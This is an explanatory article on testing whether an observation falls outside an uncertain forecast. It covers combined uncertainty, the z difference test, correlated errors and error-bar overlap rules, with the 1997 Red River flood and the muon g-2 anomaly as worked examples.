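# How to tell whether an observation falls outside a forecast when both are uncertain

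## What a forecast range says, and why single numbers mislead

Forecast verification is the practice of checking predictions against what later happened. Weather services do it routinely, and economists, engineers and anyone else who predicts a future value face the same problem. It is difficult because both the forecast and the observation are usually approximate. The forecaster gives a best guess with some spread around it, and whoever measures the outcome uses an instrument, survey or sample with its own errors. So the two numbers will usually differ even when the forecast was good.

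In an invented example, a forecaster predicts that some quantity will be "about 100" on a given date, with a typical miss of 10 and a 95% chance of landing between 80 and 120. On that date, someone measures the quantity and gets either 122 with a typical error of 10 (measurement A) or 125 with a typical error of 7 (measurement B). Would either result refute the forecast of "about 100"?

### Why the central numbers settle nothing

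If a forecast were wrong whenever it differed from the outcome, as 122 differs from 100, practically every forecast would be wrong. A temperature, a price or the height of a river can take any value on a continuous scale, so the probability that it exactly equals a value named in advance is zero. When a forecast and an outcome do match, rounding is the reason.

Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that outcomes follow a bell curve centered on 100, with a standard deviation of 10. An outcome recorded to the nearest whole number will be 100 about 4 times in 100. Recorded to one decimal place, it will be 100.0 about 4 times in 1,000. If the test is whether the recorded outcome equals 100, this forecaster fails at least 96% of the time, and more often as measurements become more precise.

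In practice people allow for "close enough", which raises the question of how close that is. The size of the gap cannot answer it alone, and neither can the gap as a percentage. The textbook chapter *Prediction intervals* works through a forecast of the Dow Jones share index. The last value in the data is 3830, and the simplest method just repeats that number for every later date. Its one-step errors have a typical size of 22 points. Say the next value comes in at 3890. That is a miss of 1.6%, which sounds small, but it lies well beyond 3787 to 3873, the 95% range for the next value. If the index instead reached 3890 ten steps later, it would sit comfortably inside the 95% range for that date, 3694 to 3966, because errors build up over time. The gap is 60 points in both cases. (A published share index has next to no measurement error, so the forecast's spread is the only yardstick needed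 here. The running example is less convenient.)

The 1997 Red River flood in North Dakota and Minnesota shows what can happen when a forecast doesn't include its uncertainty. In February, the US National Weather Service's outlook put the crest at East Grand Forks at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet with average precipitation. City officials added a 3-foot buffer to the higher number and prepared for 52 feet, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003). The river broke through the dikes and crested at 54.4 feet, causing about $4 billion in damage.

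None of the Weather Service's forecasts included a numerical measure of uncertainty, although forecasts for earlier floods at East Grand Forks had been off by about 10%, or 5 feet on a forecast of 49 feet. By that record, the miss was ordinary, and the buffer was smaller than a typical error. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, part of the agency's review, explains why this stretch of river is so hard to forecast. During that flood, river heights at the same flow of 30,000 cubic feet per second differed by as much as 6 feet. At the other forecast points on the river, the crest came within 1 to 2 feet of the outlook.

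People guessed at the uncertainty the forecast left out. According to Roger Pielke's analysis of the community's response, quoted in the online textbook *Oceanography in the 21st Century*, some took 49 feet as exact, some took it as a maximum, and others allowed for an error of anywhere from 1 to 6 feet. The Weather Service had also forecast 49 feet in 1979, when the river crested at 48.8, and that accuracy had encouraged false confidence. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) makes the general point that readers won't necessarily infer uncertainty correctly if a chart leaves it out. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) states that "no forecast is complete without a description of its uncertainty."

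### The terms

A *point estimate* is a single number given as the best guess, with no range. The forecaster's 100, the 122 of measurement A and the 49 feet at East Grand Forks are all point estimates. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, calls a point estimate used as a forecast a point forecast, and complains that forecasters sometimes quote it to an unreasonable number of digits. A forecast of 103.47 looks more careful than "about 100", but the extra digits don't show how far off the forecast might be.

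The *standard deviation* is the typical distance of individual values from their average. The values 85, 95, 100, 105 and 115 have an average of 100, and their distances from it are 15, 5, 0, 5 and 15. The squares of those distances average 100, and the square root of that, 10, is the standard deviation. (With a small sample, statisticians usually divide the sum of the squares by one less than the number of values, which here gives a standard deviation of 11.2.) The forecast in the running example also has a standard deviation of 10, so if the forecaster is right, outcomes will typically fall about 10 away from 100.

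The *standard error* is the typical error of an estimate, such as an average or a measured value. For an average of independent values, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values. If 25 values have a standard deviation of 10, their average has a standard error of 2; with 100 values, it drops to 1. The individual values are just as scattered, but the average is known more precisely. A single measurement also has a standard error. It is 10 for A and 7 for B, so B is more precise. Metrologists, who study measurement, call this the standard uncertainty. Kacker, Kessel and Sommer (2010), in *Assessing Differences Between Results Determined According to the Guide to the Expression*, stress that it should cover systematic effects, such as a miscalibrated instrument, as well as random scatter.

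The *level* of a range is the probability the forecaster assigns to the outcome falling inside it. The forecaster who gives 80 to 120 as a 95% range could describe the same forecast with a 50% range of 93 to 107, and would expect the outcome to fall outside that range half the time.

A *forecast range*, such as 80 to 120, is meant to contain a future outcome with a stated probability. Statisticians call it a prediction interval.

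A *confidence interval* is a range for an unknown fixed quantity, made by a method that captures the quantity at a stated rate. Measurement A's 95% confidence interval runs from 102 to 142 and measurement B's from 111 to 139. The 95% describes the method. If many teams measured the same quantity in the same way, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true value, but any particular interval either contains it or does not. As Chatfield explains, a forecast range involves a different sort of probability statement because the future value is still treated as random when the forecast is made. Some forecasting textbooks call a forecast range a "confidence interval", so it is safer to check what a range is supposed to contain than to rely on its label.

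### Moving between levels

Forecasters publish ranges at different levels, and comparing them requires converting them to a common scale. If the errors follow a normal curve (the symmetric bell shape), the range extends the same multiple of the standard deviation on either side of the point estimate, so the conversion is one multiplication. *Prediction intervals* lists the multipliers. The last two columns below apply them to the running example, first forwards and then backwards.

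| Level | Standard deviations each side | Range for a forecast of 100 with standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation, if 80 to 120 is a range at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 93 to 107 | 30 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 87 to 113 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 84 to 116 | 12 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 80 to 120 | 10 |

A reader can recover a forecast's standard deviation by dividing half the width of the published range by the multiplier for its level. The range 80 to 120 has a half-width of 20, so it implies a standard deviation of about 10 if it is a 95% range and about 30 if it is a 50% range. If the forecaster doesn't state the level, the reader can't tell which is meant. Different ranges can also express the same forecast. A range of 87 to 113 at 80% looks more precise than 80 to 120 at 95%, but both imply the same standard deviation.

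Officials at Grand Forks could have used this conversion to make a rough estimate of the flood risk. Treating the historical 10% error as a standard deviation of 5 feet puts the 52-foot defences 0.6 standard deviations above the 49-foot forecast. On a normal curve, the chance of a higher crest is then about 27%. This estimate is crude because it rests on a short record, but a forecast of "49 feet" alone doesn't convey a flood risk of more than one in four.

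The multipliers hold only for roughly normal errors, and Chatfield advises forecasters to check for lopsided errors and for more frequent extreme misses than a normal distribution would produce. The stated level is also only the forecaster's claim, and in practice forecast ranges tend to be too narrow, partly because forecasters calculate them assuming that their model is correct and that the future will resemble the past.

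### What an error bar shows

Graphs usually show uncertainty as an *error bar*, a line drawn through a point to mark a range. The line alone doesn't show which kind of range it marks. Statistics Done Wrong's *When differences in significance aren’t significant differences* lists three possibilities: the standard deviation of the data, the standard error of an estimate, or a confidence interval. Their widths can be very different. Suppose measurement B is the average of 25 readings with a standard deviation of 35, which gives it a standard error of 7. A bar showing one standard error runs from 118 to 132, a bar showing the 95% confidence interval runs from 111 to 139, and a bar showing one standard deviation of the readings runs from 90 to 160.

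An interval of one standard error either side of the mean has a confidence level of about 68% when the sample is large. With only three readings the level is 58%, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, so even a correctly labelled standard-error bar has a confidence level that depends on the sample size.

Researchers draw different kinds of error bars and don't always say which kind they used. In a survey of physiology papers, *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs* found that 77.6% of those with bar graphs showed the standard error and 15.3% the standard deviation. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite editorial advice* reports that about 13% of the 2015 papers in the *Journal of Neurophysiology* that had error bars never defined them. Readers tend to assume the wrong kind. *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception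 of variability and error bars within graphing* reports that when biology undergraduates explained what error bars were for, 27% mentioned the standard deviation, 6% the standard error and 2% confidence intervals.

The caption or methods section usually explains what the figure after "±" means, and it is worth checking before doing any arithmetic. "122 ± 10" could mean a standard error of 10, as in measurement A. If the 10 is the half-width of a 95% interval, the standard error is only about 5. If it is the standard deviation of 25 readings, the standard error of their average is 2. A gap of 22 from the forecast is about 2 standard errors of the measurement in the first case, 4 in the second and 11 in the third.

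### What counts as outside

An observation falls outside a forecast when the gap between them is larger than their combined uncertainty would plausibly produce, at a confidence level stated beforehand.

Both uncertainties count because the forecast is of the true value, while the observation is a measurement with its own error. The true value on the day might be 115, well within what the forecaster expected, and measurement A could still come out at 122 because of that error. Chemists and metrologists use a definition of the same form to compare two measurements. *Metrological compatibility of measurement results* (2021), an entry from IUPAC, the international chemistry union, defines two results as compatible if their difference is smaller than a chosen multiple of the uncertainty of that difference. According to the entry, this criterion replaces the older idea of "staying within the error".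 The difference test uses the same calculation, with the forecast's standard deviation in place of one measurement's uncertainty.

The word "plausibly" needs a numerical threshold, and evidence alone cannot determine it. Kacker and colleagues give two as the conventional multiple, close to the 1.96 for 95%, and say that the choice is largely a matter of agreement because the parties must accept its consequences. At 95%, a forecaster and a measuring team who have both described their errors perfectly will still get a result of "outside" one time in twenty.

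People comparing a forecast with an observation have to agree on the confidence level before they see the gap between the two. Otherwise, they could choose the level that gives the result they want. For example, a gap 1.8 times as large as its own standard deviation is outside the forecast at the 90% level, where the threshold is 1.64, but inside it at the 95% level, where the threshold is 1.96.

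Most people who compare a forecast with an outcome use one of three shortcuts. Some check only whether the observed 122 is close to the central forecast of 100, which ignores both uncertainties. Others apply the containment rule and check whether 122 lies inside the forecast range of 80 to 120, which ignores the measurement error. Others apply the overlap rule and check whether the forecast range overlaps the measurement's range of 102 to 142, which uses both uncertainties but combines them in the wrong way.

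## Testing the difference against both uncertainties

The correct way to combine the two uncertainties is to assume that the forecaster and the measuring team have both described their errors accurately, then work out how far apart their numbers would usually be. If the actual gap is much larger, at least one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

### Deriving the test

Call the forecast F, the observation O and the true value on the day T. The forecast's error is F − T, with a typical size of 10 in the running example. The measurement's error is O − T, with a typical size of 10 for measurement A and 7 for measurement B. Nobody knows T, so nobody knows either error. But T cancels out of the difference between them, and that difference is the gap:

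O − F = (O − T) − (F − T)

The typical size of the gap therefore depends only on the two errors. A standard deviation is the square root of an average squared distance, so the next step is to square the gap. With a for the forecast's error and b for the measurement's,

(b − a)² = a² + b² − 2ab

If both errors average zero over many repetitions, a² averages out at the forecast's *variance* (the square of its standard deviation) and b² at the measurement's variance. The last term depends on whether the errors are related. If they are independent, a forecast that is too high is as likely to be paired with a low measurement as a high one, so the positive and negative values of ab cancel in the long run, leaving the sum of the two variances. The variances add even though the gap is a subtraction, because an error in either number can widen the gap.

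Suppose the forecast and the measurement each miss by exactly 10, independently and with equal chance of being high or low. Half the time they miss in the same direction and the gap between them is 0. The other half, they miss in opposite directions and the gap is 20. The squares of these gaps, 0 and 400, average 200, and the square root of 200 is about 14.1. Adding 10 and 10, as the overlap rule in effect does, gives 20, which is too large because the errors often cancel.

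The *combined uncertainty* is the square root of the summed variances, and the *standardised difference*, z, is the gap divided by it:

z = (O − F) / √(forecast variance + measurement variance)

The difference test calls an observation outside the forecast when the absolute value of z exceeds the agreed threshold. For measurement A, the gap is 22 and the variances are 100 and 100. The combined uncertainty is √200, or 14.1, so z is 1.56. This is below 1.96, so A is not outside the forecast at the 95% level. For measurement B, the gap is 25 and the variances are 100 and 49. The combined uncertainty is √149, or 12.2, so z is 2.05 and B is just outside. If the forecast and measurement errors were described correctly, a gap at least as large as A's would occur about 12% of the time, and one at least as large as B's about 4% of the time.

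B falls outside the forecast only because it has both a slightly larger gap and better precision. A reading of 125 with a standard error of 10 would give a z of 1.77, and a reading of 122 with a standard error of 7 would give 1.80, so both would fall inside. B is also only narrowly outside, and would fall inside if the forecaster's typical miss were 10.7 instead of 10.

The same test can be written as a range for the difference, which is the gap plus or minus 1.96 times the combined uncertainty. For A this is 22 ± 28, or −6 to 50. For B it is 25 ± 24, or 1 to 49. The two forms always agree, because the range includes zero exactly when the gap is less than 1.96 times the combined uncertainty. The range is often more useful to report because it is in the units of the forecast. A is compatible with a forecast centred 6 too high or 50 too low, which "not outside" doesn't convey.

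A forecaster who knows the instrument's uncertainty in advance can also do the calculation before the outcome arrives. The forecast range for the true value is 80 to 120, but the range for a reading as noisy as A is 100 ± 28, or 72 to 128, and for one as noisy as B it is 76 to 124. Checking whether a reading lies inside the range for its noise level is equivalent to the difference test.

### What belongs in the observation's uncertainty

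A published standard error often leaves out some of the uncertainty that the test should include. The instrument may have random noise and may also read consistently high or low. Measuring only part of what the forecast covers, such as 1,000 households out of a million, adds sampling error. Statistical offices revise many figures, such as output and employment, after their first release, so comparing a first release with a forecast of the final figure requires an allowance for revision. The measured quantity may also differ slightly from the forecast one, as when someone checks a forecast of a city's average temperature against a thermometer at the airport.

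Independent parts of a standard error combine as before, by adding their squares and taking the square root. Measurement B's standard error of 7 could consist of an instrument error of 3, a sampling error of 6 and a revision error of 2, since 9 + 36 + 4 = 49. The largest part accounts for most of the total. Removing the revision error altogether would only reduce the total from 7 to 6.7, so the small parts are rarely worth much effort.

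Omitting a large part of the uncertainty can change the result. Suppose the measuring team forgot that B measures something slightly different from what the forecaster meant, and that the two typically differ by 5. Including this difference raises the measurement variance from 49 to 74 and lowers z from 2.05 to 1.90, so B no longer falls outside the forecast.

If the mismatch has a known direction, the team should correct for it first. When the airport is on average 2 degrees warmer than the city, they can subtract 2 degrees and count only the uncertainty in that correction. Taking more readings doesn't reduce this sort of error. If a thermometer is badly calibrated, the average of a hundred readings has a small standard error when calculated only from their scatter, but the average is still off by the full calibration error.

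### Counting the measurement noise twice

The derivation assumed that the forecaster's 10 describes uncertainty about the true value. But many forecasters estimate their typical error by comparing past forecasts with published measurements, so the estimate already includes measurement noise. The 10% error at East Grand Forks came from comparing old forecasts with recorded crests, so it includes whatever error the river gauges had. A statistical model fitted to past measurements also has measurement noise in its forecast range if that range comes from the scatter of those measurements around the model.

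If the running forecast's uncertainty of 10 came from past measurements as noisy as B, it already includes B's uncertainty of 7. Then z for B is 25 divided by 10, or 2.5. Adding 7² = 49 to the variance would count that noise twice, lowering z to 2.05 and making the test too lenient.

If a new measurement is noisier than the ones the forecaster learned from, the tester should subtract the old noise variance from the forecast's variance and add the new noise variance. For a forecast based on measurements like B and tested with measurement A, the variance is 100 − 49 + 100 = 151, the combined uncertainty is 12.3 and z is 1.79.

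A forecast of an instrument's reading can't have a smaller spread than the instrument's noise. If someone gives 10 as the standard deviation for a reading as noisy as A, that leaves no room for uncertainty about the true value. Either the forecaster claims to know the true value exactly or, much more likely, the 10 describes uncertainty about the true value and A's noise still has to be included.

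### Errors that the forecast and the observation share

When the two errors are related, the term −2ab no longer averages out to zero. The long-run average of ab is the *covariance* of the errors, and the full formula is:

combined variance = forecast variance + measurement variance − 2 × covariance

A forecast and a measurement can share an error if the forecaster's model was built from historical readings taken with the same instrument that measures the outcome. If the instrument reads consistently high or low by some unknown amount, typically 5, the error shifts both together and doesn't affect the gap. It still adds 25 to each variance, so the covariance is 25. For B, the combined variance is 100 + 49 − 50 = 99 and z is 2.51. Ignoring the shared error would give 2.05 and understate the evidence against the forecast.

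A shared error can also move the numbers in opposite directions. For example, both may depend on the same temperature reading, and a reading that is too high raises the forecast but lowers the corrected measurement. If the error again typically shifts each number by 5, the covariance is −25, the combined variance for B is 199 and z is only 1.77.

| Assumption | z for A | z for B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, forecast of the true value | 1.56 | 2.05 |
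| Forecast and measured quantities typically differ by 5 | 1.47 | 1.90 |
| Forecast's 10 already includes noise like B's | 1.79 | 2.50 |
| Shared error of 5 in the same direction | 1.80 | 2.51 |
| Shared error of 5 in opposite directions | 1.39 | 1.77 |

A is below 1.96 on every row, so the question of which assumption is right can be left open. For B it can't.

The covariance is often unknown, and a practical approach is to calculate z twice, assuming no correlation and then full correlation. Boccaletti, Borsanyi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* when they compared a new result with their group's 2020 result. The two calculations shared some methods, so some of their errors were probably related. The results differed by 7.6, with an uncertainty of 5.2 if some of the systematic errors were uncorrelated and 4.5 if they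 were fully correlated. The resulting z values are 1.5 and 1.7, and neither is a cause for concern.

### The muon's magnetism

For two decades, physicists had applied the difference test to the problem that group was working on, and the results grew steadily more alarming until the prediction changed.

The muon is a short-lived particle about 200 times heavier than the electron, and it behaves like a tiny bar magnet. A number called g describes how strong the magnet is. For a muon in isolation, g would be exactly 2. But according to quantum theory, the muon keeps emitting and reabsorbing other particles, which raises g slightly. As Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Big Quantum Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* explains, every kind of particle has some effect, including any that nobody has discovered. Physicists can use the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, to calculate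 how large the excess should be if no others exist. If the measured excess doesn't match, an unknown particle may be responsible.

Physicists usually state the excess as half of g − 2, which is about 0.00116592. Values below are in units of 10⁻¹¹, so 0.00116592071 becomes 116,592,071, and each figure after "±" is one standard error. The prediction and the measurement both estimate a constant of nature, so the prediction's uncertainty comes only from the calculation and not from randomness in the outcome, but the test is the same. Physicists quote z as a number of "sigma" and, by convention, want 5 before they claim a discovery.

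In the experiment described in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon* (Hertzog and Hoferichter, 2026), muons are stored in a magnetic ring with a radius of about 7 metres. If g were exactly 2, a muon's magnetic axis would turn at the same rate as the muon goes around the ring. Because g is larger, the axis turns faster, and the difference between the two rates is proportional to g − 2. The muons decay into positrons, and the highest-energy positrons tend to come out in the direction of the axis, so the number reaching the detectors oscillates regularly. The experimenters also need the strength of the magnetic field, which they measure using protons in the same field.

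The error bar on this measurement includes most of the kinds of uncertainty an observation can have. *Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Hertzog and Hoferichter, 2025) gives the statistical part for the experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, as 98 parts per billion, which comes from counting a finite number of decays. The systematic part is 78, and uncertainty in constants taken from other experiments adds 23. The square root of the summed squares is 127. The experimenters also corrected for known effects, such as the electric fields that keep the muons in place. These corrections raise the result by about 600 parts per billion, almost five times the final uncertainty, but only the uncertainty in them went into the error bar. The Fermilab team also revised the results of an earlier experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, using newer values of the constants.

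*The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues, 2020) gave a large group of theorists' consensus prediction, 116,591,810 ± 43. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (Abi, Albahri and colleagues, 2021) reported Fermilab's first result, 116,592,040 ± 54, which was 3.3 sigma above the prediction. Averaging that result with the Brookhaven measurements gave 116,592,061 ± 41, which was 251 above the prediction. The combined uncertainty was √(41² + 43²), or 59, so z was 4.2. If both error bars were right, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 40,000 tries.

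Fermilab's final result came in June 2025. Including it, Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) put the world average at 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*. To keep the team from steering towards an expected answer, physicists outside the collaboration set a hidden offset in the experiment's clock, which the team removed only after finishing and freezing the analysis.

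A week before this average was published, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 2020 prediction with 116,592,033 ± 62. The average differs from the new prediction by 38 ± 63, a z of 0.6. Against the 2020 prediction, the difference would have been well past the discovery threshold.

| Measurement | Prediction | Gap | Combined uncertainty | z |
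|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermilab alone, 2021 | 2020 | 230 | 69 | 3.3 |
| World average, 2021 | 2020 | 251 | 59 | 4.2 |
| World average, 2025 | 2020 | 261.5 | 45 | 5.8 |
| World average, 2025 | 2025 | 38 | 63 | 0.6 |

Between 2021 and 2025 the measured average rose by 10.5, about a quarter of its 2021 standard error. The prediction rose by 223, or 5.2 times its 2020 standard error. The prediction's standard error also grew, from 43 to 62, but this explains little of the change in z. With the old central value and the new standard error, z would still be 4.1.

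The 2021 arithmetic was correct, and a prediction of 116,591,810 with an uncertainty of 43 does give 4.2 sigma. The weak point was the 43, which would have had to be about 120, nearly three times as large, for the 2021 average to count as "not outside" at 95%. The test is only as reliable as the error bars that go into it. A large z can mean that someone has underestimated an error or that the theory behind the prediction is false, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

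### Why the prediction moved

Nearly all the uncertainty in the prediction comes from one small term. The muon's electromagnetic interactions contribute 116,584,718.8 ± 0.2, and the weak nuclear force contributes 154.4 ± 0.4. The strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, contributes in two ways. Photons scattering off each other through particles made of quarks add 115.5 ± 9.9. *Hadronic vacuum polarisation*, in which a photon briefly turns into such particles and back, adds 7,045 ± 61. This last term is about 0.006% of the total, but because the variances add, it accounts for 97% of the prediction's variance.

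Physicists have two ways to calculate this term. In the older, data-driven method, experimenters collide electrons with positrons and count how often the collisions produce particles made of quarks, and theorists convert those counts into the effect on the muon. The newer method, *lattice QCD*, uses a supercomputer to simulate the strong force on a fine grid of points in space and time.

The 2020 prediction used the data-driven method. Two of the most important collider experiments, BaBar in California and KLOE in Italy, already disagreed, so the theorists added an extra uncertainty to allow for it (Hertzog and Hoferichter, 2025). This proved too small in 2023, when another experiment, CMD-3 in Novosibirsk, published a rate for the most important process that was clearly higher than the earlier ones, including its own predecessor's. A panel of experts questioned the CMD-3 team about every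 part of the analysis and found no fault. By 2025, Aliberti and colleagues judged that the collider results were too far apart for a meaningful average, and could see no scientific reason to exclude any of them.

They used a lattice average instead, which drew on 17 papers from 8 groups. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026) write in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* that early lattice results couldn't help decide between the 2020 prediction and the measurement, because their uncertainties were so large that they were consistent with both. In 2020, the Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal group produced the first lattice calculation with an error below 1%. According to *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026), it brought the prediction to within about two standard deviations of experiment.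 Other groups later got similar values. Aliberti and colleagues write that switching methods moved the central value, "unfortunately, by more than the uncertainty quoted" in 2020.

The most precise calculation so far, by Boccaletti and colleagues (*Nature*, April 2026), gives 116,592,052 ± 36. It differs from the measurement by about 20, and the combined uncertainty is 39, so z is 0.5. Before starting the analysis, the group multiplied their data by unknown random numbers, which they removed only when the manuscript was almost complete. More than 95% of the strong-force term comes from the lattice, and the rest comes from collider data at low energies, where the experiments agree.

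For that last portion, Stokes and colleagues knowingly counted some errors more than once by adding several overlapping allowances for possible errors in the collider data. This doubled the portion's uncertainty but had a negligible effect on the total, because the portion is a small part of the sum. Double counting matters most when it affects the largest error.

The dispute over the collider data is still open. For one part of the strong-force term, which lattice groups can calculate especially well, Boccaletti and colleagues' result is 6.2 sigma from the value based on KLOE's data and 3.5 sigma from the one based on BaBar's, but only 1.3 sigma from the one based on CMD-3's. The same pattern appears in a much smaller term. *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, 2026) gives a value of −101.57 ± 0.60 for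 that term, which is 1.4 sigma below the 2025 consensus value and 4.6 sigma away from data-driven values that leave out CMD-3.

This looks like good evidence for CMD-3. Quanta Magazine reports that preliminary data from the other detector at the Novosibirsk collider seem to match CMD-3's rate, but that a 2023 analysis of BaBar data supports the older one. Nobody has found a mistake in the four decades of earlier measurements. So Penn State's *Particle thought to break physics followed rules all along* (2026) goes too far in calling the old discrepancy "a fluke in calculation, not nature." The gap between the muon measurement and the prediction has closed, but two ways of making the prediction now disagree. One possible explanation is still an unknown particle, this time affecting the electron-positron collisions.

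4gravitons' *Why Solving the Muon Puzzle Doesn’t Solve the Puzzle* (2025) argues that the more important question is how researchers came to be so confident in numbers that disagree. Physicists had good reasons to trust the data-driven method in 2020, and they still have those reasons.

The Brookhaven and Fermilab measurements agree well, but they aren't fully independent. Fermilab reused Brookhaven's ring magnet, and both experiments worked on the same principle at the same muon energy, so comparing them would not reveal an error common to both. An experiment in preparation at the J-PARC laboratory in Japan will use slower muons in a smaller ring, without the electric fields that required the largest correction at Fermilab.

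## Judging by eye whether two ranges overlap

When a graph shows a forecast and a measurement side by side, few people calculate z. Most check whether the two error bars overlap. By this rule, neither measurement in the running example counts against the forecast, although the difference test puts B outside it. A's range of 102 to 142 and the forecast range overlap from 102 to 120, and B's range of 111 to 139 and the forecast range overlap from 111 to 120.

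The overlap rule ignores how unlikely it is that the forecast and the measurement are both well off in opposite directions. It seems sensible because any value in the overlap lies inside both ranges, so both could be right. But if the true value was 115, the forecast was 15 too low, or 1.5 of its standard deviations, and measurement B was 10 too high, or 1.4 of its standard errors. Either error alone would be unremarkable, but two such errors at once, in opposite directions, are much rarer.

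### How far apart the ranges have to be

The forecast range reaches 1.96 standard deviations above its centre, and the measurement's range reaches 1.96 standard errors below its own. The two stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds

1.96 × (forecast standard deviation + measurement standard error)

Checking whether the ranges overlap adds the two uncertainties, while the difference test takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which is always smaller. Lanzante (2005), in *A Cautionary Note on the Use of Error Bars*, explains this with a right triangle, an analogy borrowed from the statisticians Schenker and Gentleman. The two uncertainties are the short sides, and the combined uncertainty is the long side, which is always shorter than the other two added together. For B, the short sides are 10 and 7, which add up to 17, and the long side is 12.2. A reading as precise as B would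 have to reach 133 for the ranges to separate, but only 124 for the difference test to place it outside the forecast.

The containment rule errs in the other direction because it ignores the measurement's uncertainty. It compares the gap with 1.96 × 10 alone, so any reading above 120 counts as outside. That includes both A and B, which only the difference test separates.

The table compares the three rules when the two uncertainties are equal, as they are for A. A false alarm means calling an observation outside the forecast when the forecaster and the measuring team both described their errors correctly. The last column shows how often each rule would detect forecasts centred 40 too low.

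| Rule | Gap needed, in standard errors | Gap needed for A | False alarms | Catches a forecast centred 40 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 1.96 | 20 | 17% | 93% |
| Difference test | 2.77 | 28 | 5% | 81% |
| Overlap | 3.92 | 39 | 0.6% | 52% |

Someone who uses the overlap rule believes they are testing at the 95% level, but the actual level is about 99.4%. As a result, they miss almost half of the forecasts that are off by 40, while the difference test misses a fifth.

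The 17% for containment has a counterpart in research on how scientists read confidence intervals. If a team repeats a measurement with the same precision, the new result falls inside the first measurement's 95% confidence interval only 83.4% of the time, because both results have errors. Many researchers expect 95%. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that found this misconception among about 740 researchers. Applying the containment rule to a forecast of the true value is the same mistake.

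### When one uncertainty is much smaller

How much the rules disagree depends on the ratio of the two uncertainties. In the table, the forecast's standard deviation stays at 10 and the measurement's standard error varies. The difference test has a false-alarm rate of 5% in every row.

| Measurement's standard error | Containment: false alarms | Overlap: false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 3.2% |
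| 20 | 38% | 0.9% |
| 10 (as for A) | 17% | 0.6% |
| 7 (as for B) | 11% | 0.6% |
| 2.5 | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 5.1% | 3.2% |

As the measurement becomes more precise, the three rules converge, because the triangle collapses into a single line. This is why the forecast range alone was enough for the share index. The overlap rule converges slowly, and its false-alarm rate is still only 3.2% when the measurement is ten times as precise as the forecast.

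When a very precise forecast is tested with a noisy measurement, the overlap rule and the difference test still give nearly the same answer, but containment becomes useless. If the measurement's standard error is 100, most readings fall outside a forecast range of 80 to 120 even when the forecast is perfect. In that case, containment works better in reverse, by checking whether the forecast lies inside the measurement's range.

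Lanzante points out that in practice the two uncertainties are often similar and rarely very different, and the overlap rule is most lenient when they are similar.

### What overlap implies

Schenker and Gentleman (2001) showed that if two 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, the difference between the estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that z exceeds 1.96. If the intervals do overlap, the difference may or may not be significant. Yasenov (2022), in *Overlapping Confidence Intervals and Statistical (In)Significance*, repeats their example of two proportions, 0.56 and 0.44, each with a standard error of 0.0351. The intervals overlap, running from 0.49 to 0.63 and from 0.37 to 0.51. But the difference is significant, because its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.22 and excludes zero.

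If two 95% ranges with normal errors don't overlap, the observation and forecast differ significantly, even if their errors are correlated. The combined uncertainty is largest when the two errors always point in opposite directions, and then it equals the sum of the two separate uncertainties, which is 17 for B. A gap wide enough to separate the ranges therefore always gives a z above 1.96. Lytsy and colleagues nevertheless call inferring significance from non-overlap a misconception, and Yasenov's introduction also treats it as an error.

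The warning does hold for shorter bars. When two bars of one standard error each just touch, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. The warning also holds for someone who compares many results and reports only the pair furthest apart.

### Reading the amount of overlap

A reader who has only a graph can learn more from how much the ranges overlap than from whether they overlap at all. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2009) gives rules for estimating a p-value from the amount of overlap. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the stated errors are the only source of difference between the two numbers. It is 0.12 for A and 0.04 for B. Cumming measures the overlap in *arms*, where an arm is half the width of a range. When the two ranges have different widths, the unit is the average of their arms.

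| Position of two 95% ranges | p for equal widths | Cumming's rule of eye |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap by one arm | 0.17 | about 0.2 |
| Overlap by half an arm | 0.038 | about 0.05 |
| Just touching | 0.006 | about 0.01 |
| Separated by half an arm | 0.0005 | about 0.001 |

The half-arm rule follows from the triangle. If both arms have length w, the ranges touch when their centres are 2w apart, but z reaches 1.96 when the centres are √2 × w apart, or about 1.41w. The ranges then still overlap by about 0.59w. Cumming rounds this overlap down to half an arm so that the rule also works for ranges of somewhat different widths.

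The half-arm rule works on the running example. The forecast range and B's range overlap by 8.3, almost exactly half their average arm of 16.7, so B is on the edge of being outside. A's range overlaps the forecast range by 17.2, or 0.88 of their average arm, so A is inside.

Cumming tested the rules by varying sample sizes and widths, and found them accurate enough for averages if each sample has at least 10 values and neither range is more than twice as wide as the other. The two errors must also be independent. Cumming and Finch, in *Inference by Eye* (2005), who first proposed the rules, give the example of one group of people tested before and after a treatment. Someone who scores high beforehand will probably score high afterwards, so the before and after averages share much of their error. The two separate ranges don't reveal how much, and the reader needs a range for the change itself.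 (If a forecaster worked out a range on a log scale, the comparison belongs on that scale too.)

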